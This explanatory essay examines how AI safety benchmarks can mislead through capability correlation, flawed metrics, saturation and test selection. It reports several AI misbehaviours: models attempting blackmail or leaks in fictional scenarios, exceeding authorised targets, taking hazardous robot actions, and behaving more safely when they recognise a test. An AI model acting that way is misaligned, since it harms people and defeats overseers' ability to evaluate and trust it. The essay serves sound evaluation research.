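A new model can score higher on a safety benchmark simply because it is more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how common this was among the benchmarks of the time. They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks and put the benchmarks on a common scale. As each model's capability score, they used the first principal component, the weighted sum of scores that varied most between models. It captured 71% of the variation. They then calculated the rank correlation between the capability score and the score on each safety benchmark, with higher always meaning safer.

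| Benchmark | What a higher score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Better recognition of moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Fewer common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Answers closer to human preferences | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Less discrimination in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | More resistance to prompts that try to defeat safeguards | −0.31 |
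| Sycophancy | Less repetition of the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Less hazardous knowledge | −0.88 |

Capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another, so the benchmarks in the first three rows track capability as closely as ordinary capability tests do. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined also tracked capability, and that developers could present capability gains as progress in safety.

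The Brier score shows how capability can enter a safety measure through its formula. Researchers use it to test calibration, which is whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a model is right a fraction a of the time when its confidence is c, then

Brier score = average of (a − c)² + average of a(1 − a),

where lower is better. Only the first term measures calibration. A model that is 60% confident and right 60% of the time scores 0.24, and one that is 90% confident and right 90% of the time scores 0.09. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the second looks much better because it is more accurate. In the study, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while a measure based on the first term alone had one of 0.20.

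This problem is most serious when someone compares different models. If a developer treats only one model, a flat capability score makes it hard to attribute a rise in its TruthfulQA score to greater capability. On benchmarks where safety scores correlate negatively with capability, such as WMDP, a damaged model can look safer, as happened after unlearning by gradient ascent.

More recent evidence suggests that capability leaves a lot of safety unexplained. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025, using MMLU and GPQA to measure capability. One test counted how often a model avoided blackmail or leaking information in fictional scenarios. Across 21 models, its correlation with capability was −0.44, so more capable models tended to behave worse. The correlation weakened to −0.16 in an expanded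 panel of 40 models, but the 95% interval for the change ran from −0.25 to +0.78, so the weakening may be due to chance.

Models of similar capability often differed greatly in safety. Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral Large scored 46.7% and 44.0% on GPQA, but 0.78 and 0.24 out of 1 for safety on AgentHarm, which asks agents to carry out harmful tasks. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt as safe, which may partly explain why the small Llama 3.1 8B had the highest safety score, 0.89. Incompetence can't be the whole explanation, because the similarly weak Mistral Nemo scored only 0.35.

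The audit also found a score that rewards a model for showing no judgement at all. R-Judge asks whether recorded agent sessions are unsafe, and its main metric, F1, combines the share of unsafe sessions that the model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. If a fraction π of the sessions are unsafe, a model that always answers "unsafe" gets

F1 = 2π / (1 + π).

With π = 0.527, labelling every session unsafe gives an F1 of 0.69. This is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models tested, all of which could tell safe sessions from unsafe ones to some extent. An intervention that only made a model more likely to label any session unsafe could therefore raise its F1. Labelling every session unsafe would score only 0.5 on balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on safe and unsafe sessions.

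Small panels of models can produce convincing patterns by chance. Wang and colleagues saw an apparent trade-off between recognising harmless sessions on R-Judge and refusing harmful tasks on AgentHarm, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, but the correlation was +0.02 across 18 models. A quarter of random seven-model subsets of the 18 had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

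### Perfect scores

Safety tests can saturate too. One of Wang and colleagues' tests combined each of 50 forbidden requests with the same role-play prompt, which was designed to defeat safeguards, and 11 of the 22 models refused every request. Those 11 models tied, although some may have been much easier to manipulate than others. When scores were averaged over three such prompts, no model got the maximum score, and the adjusted correlation with AgentHarm rose from 0.50 to 0.72.

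A perfect score on 50 requests is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6%. A model with a 2% failure rate would get a perfect score about 36% of the time, and in those cases an intervention that cut the rate to 1% could not improve the score.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company dropped two tests of prompt injection, in which malicious instructions are hidden in material the model reads, because recent models had saturated them. On a remaining test, the success rate rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, which means the failure rate fell by about 94%, from 3.77% to 0.21%. Failure rates are therefore easier to interpret when scores are near the maximum.

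Even a perfect safety score doesn't prove that the behaviour has been removed. OpenAI reports that, in a new test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible, its previous model did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 0%. In the system card, OpenAI warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

Replacing an easy test with a harder one can also favour the new model. OpenAI built some of its tests from prompts that earlier models had handled badly, and notes that low scores for those models are therefore expected. Suppose two models each fail on 10% of requests, at random and independently. On a test made only of the first model's failures, the first scores 0% and the second about 90%, although neither is safer. To avoid this, a developer can include prompts chosen without regard to which ones either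 model failed.

### Models that recognise a test

A safety score may also improve because a model has become better at recognising tests. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) found that frontier models distinguish test transcripts from real use well above chance. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic describes the model's awareness of being tested as significant and not always mentioned in its reasoning. Anthropic also reports that Sonnet 5 did better than its predecessor on most alignment measures but mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models. These two changes may be unrelated, but the increase in mentions of testing makes the better alignment results harder to interpret.

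In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark of models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes where its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. Suppose suspicion causes the whole difference. If an intervention only made the model more suspicious, so that it suspected a test in 60% of hazardous episodes instead of 10%, its measured rate of unsafe actions would fall from 37.5% to 30%, even though it would act unsafely just as often as before when it didn't suspect a test.

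It is uncertain whether suspicion has this effect, because the episodes that arouse suspicion may be ones that a model would handle more safely anyway. In one *SayDo* episode, the model reasoned that it was in a simulated test and that the correct behaviour might be to refuse, but then carried out the hazardous instruction. Experiments that directly change awareness give mixed results. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites research in which altering a model's internal representation of being tested changed how often it complied with harmful requests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a study of open-weight reasoning models in which adding or removing remarks about a test had little or no effect on the answers.

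Evaluators already limit their conclusions because of this problem. Willison (2025) noted that Anthropic withheld full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on scenarios involving blackmail and other crimes because the model often recognised them as tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model for the same reason. Transformer reported that Apollo Research, which tested GPT-6 Astra, said low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment".

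Developers can report unsafe behaviour separately for runs with and without signs of suspicion, but this won't catch suspicion that a model leaves out of its reasoning. Internal measurements might help, but in *An Emergent Mirage*, changes in weights and gradients during training did not reliably coincide with models becoming misaligned or aligned again.

### Publishing scores from before and after

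A safety score measured only after an intervention can't show how much the intervention changed the model's behaviour. If a model complies with 2% of dangerous requests after safety training, the training may have reduced the rate from 60% or from only 3%. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies should publish results from both before and after, since either alone can mislead.

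*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025) distinguishes between tests run before and after mitigation. Tests before mitigation show what a model could help someone do if its safeguards failed, for example because an attacker stole the weights or further training undid the safeguards. Tests after mitigation show whether the model refuses. The paper illustrates the difference with four models that were then current. The researchers had no access to versions without safeguards, so they used the released models' accuracy on the WMDP chemistry questions as a substitute for the first measurement. For the second, they turned the questions into realistic dangerous requests.

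| Model | Accuracy on hazardous chemistry questions | Dangerous requests fulfilled |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Under 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Under 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Under 15% |

o1 looks about as safe as Gemini if only refusals are measured, but it would be more useful to an attacker who got past its safeguards. A knowledge test alone makes o1 look as dangerous as GPT-4o, although GPT-4o complied far more often. Bowen and colleagues reviewed company reports in 2025 and found that most gave only one of these two kinds of result.

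Publishing detailed results on dangerous capabilities could help attackers. Bowen and colleagues suggest that companies at least disclose whether a model exceeds thresholds set in advance, and give government institutes access to the version without mitigations. There may also be no single "before" version to test, which is a harder problem. OpenAI says that its alignment work on GPT-6 Astra ranged from the pretraining data to the grading of answers during reinforcement learning. It runs many of its safety tests without outer safeguards such as filters, but the model in those tests has already had its safety training. For such a model, a company could publish results from before and after each stage it can separate. For the stages it can't separate, it could train a smaller comparison model without the safety data.
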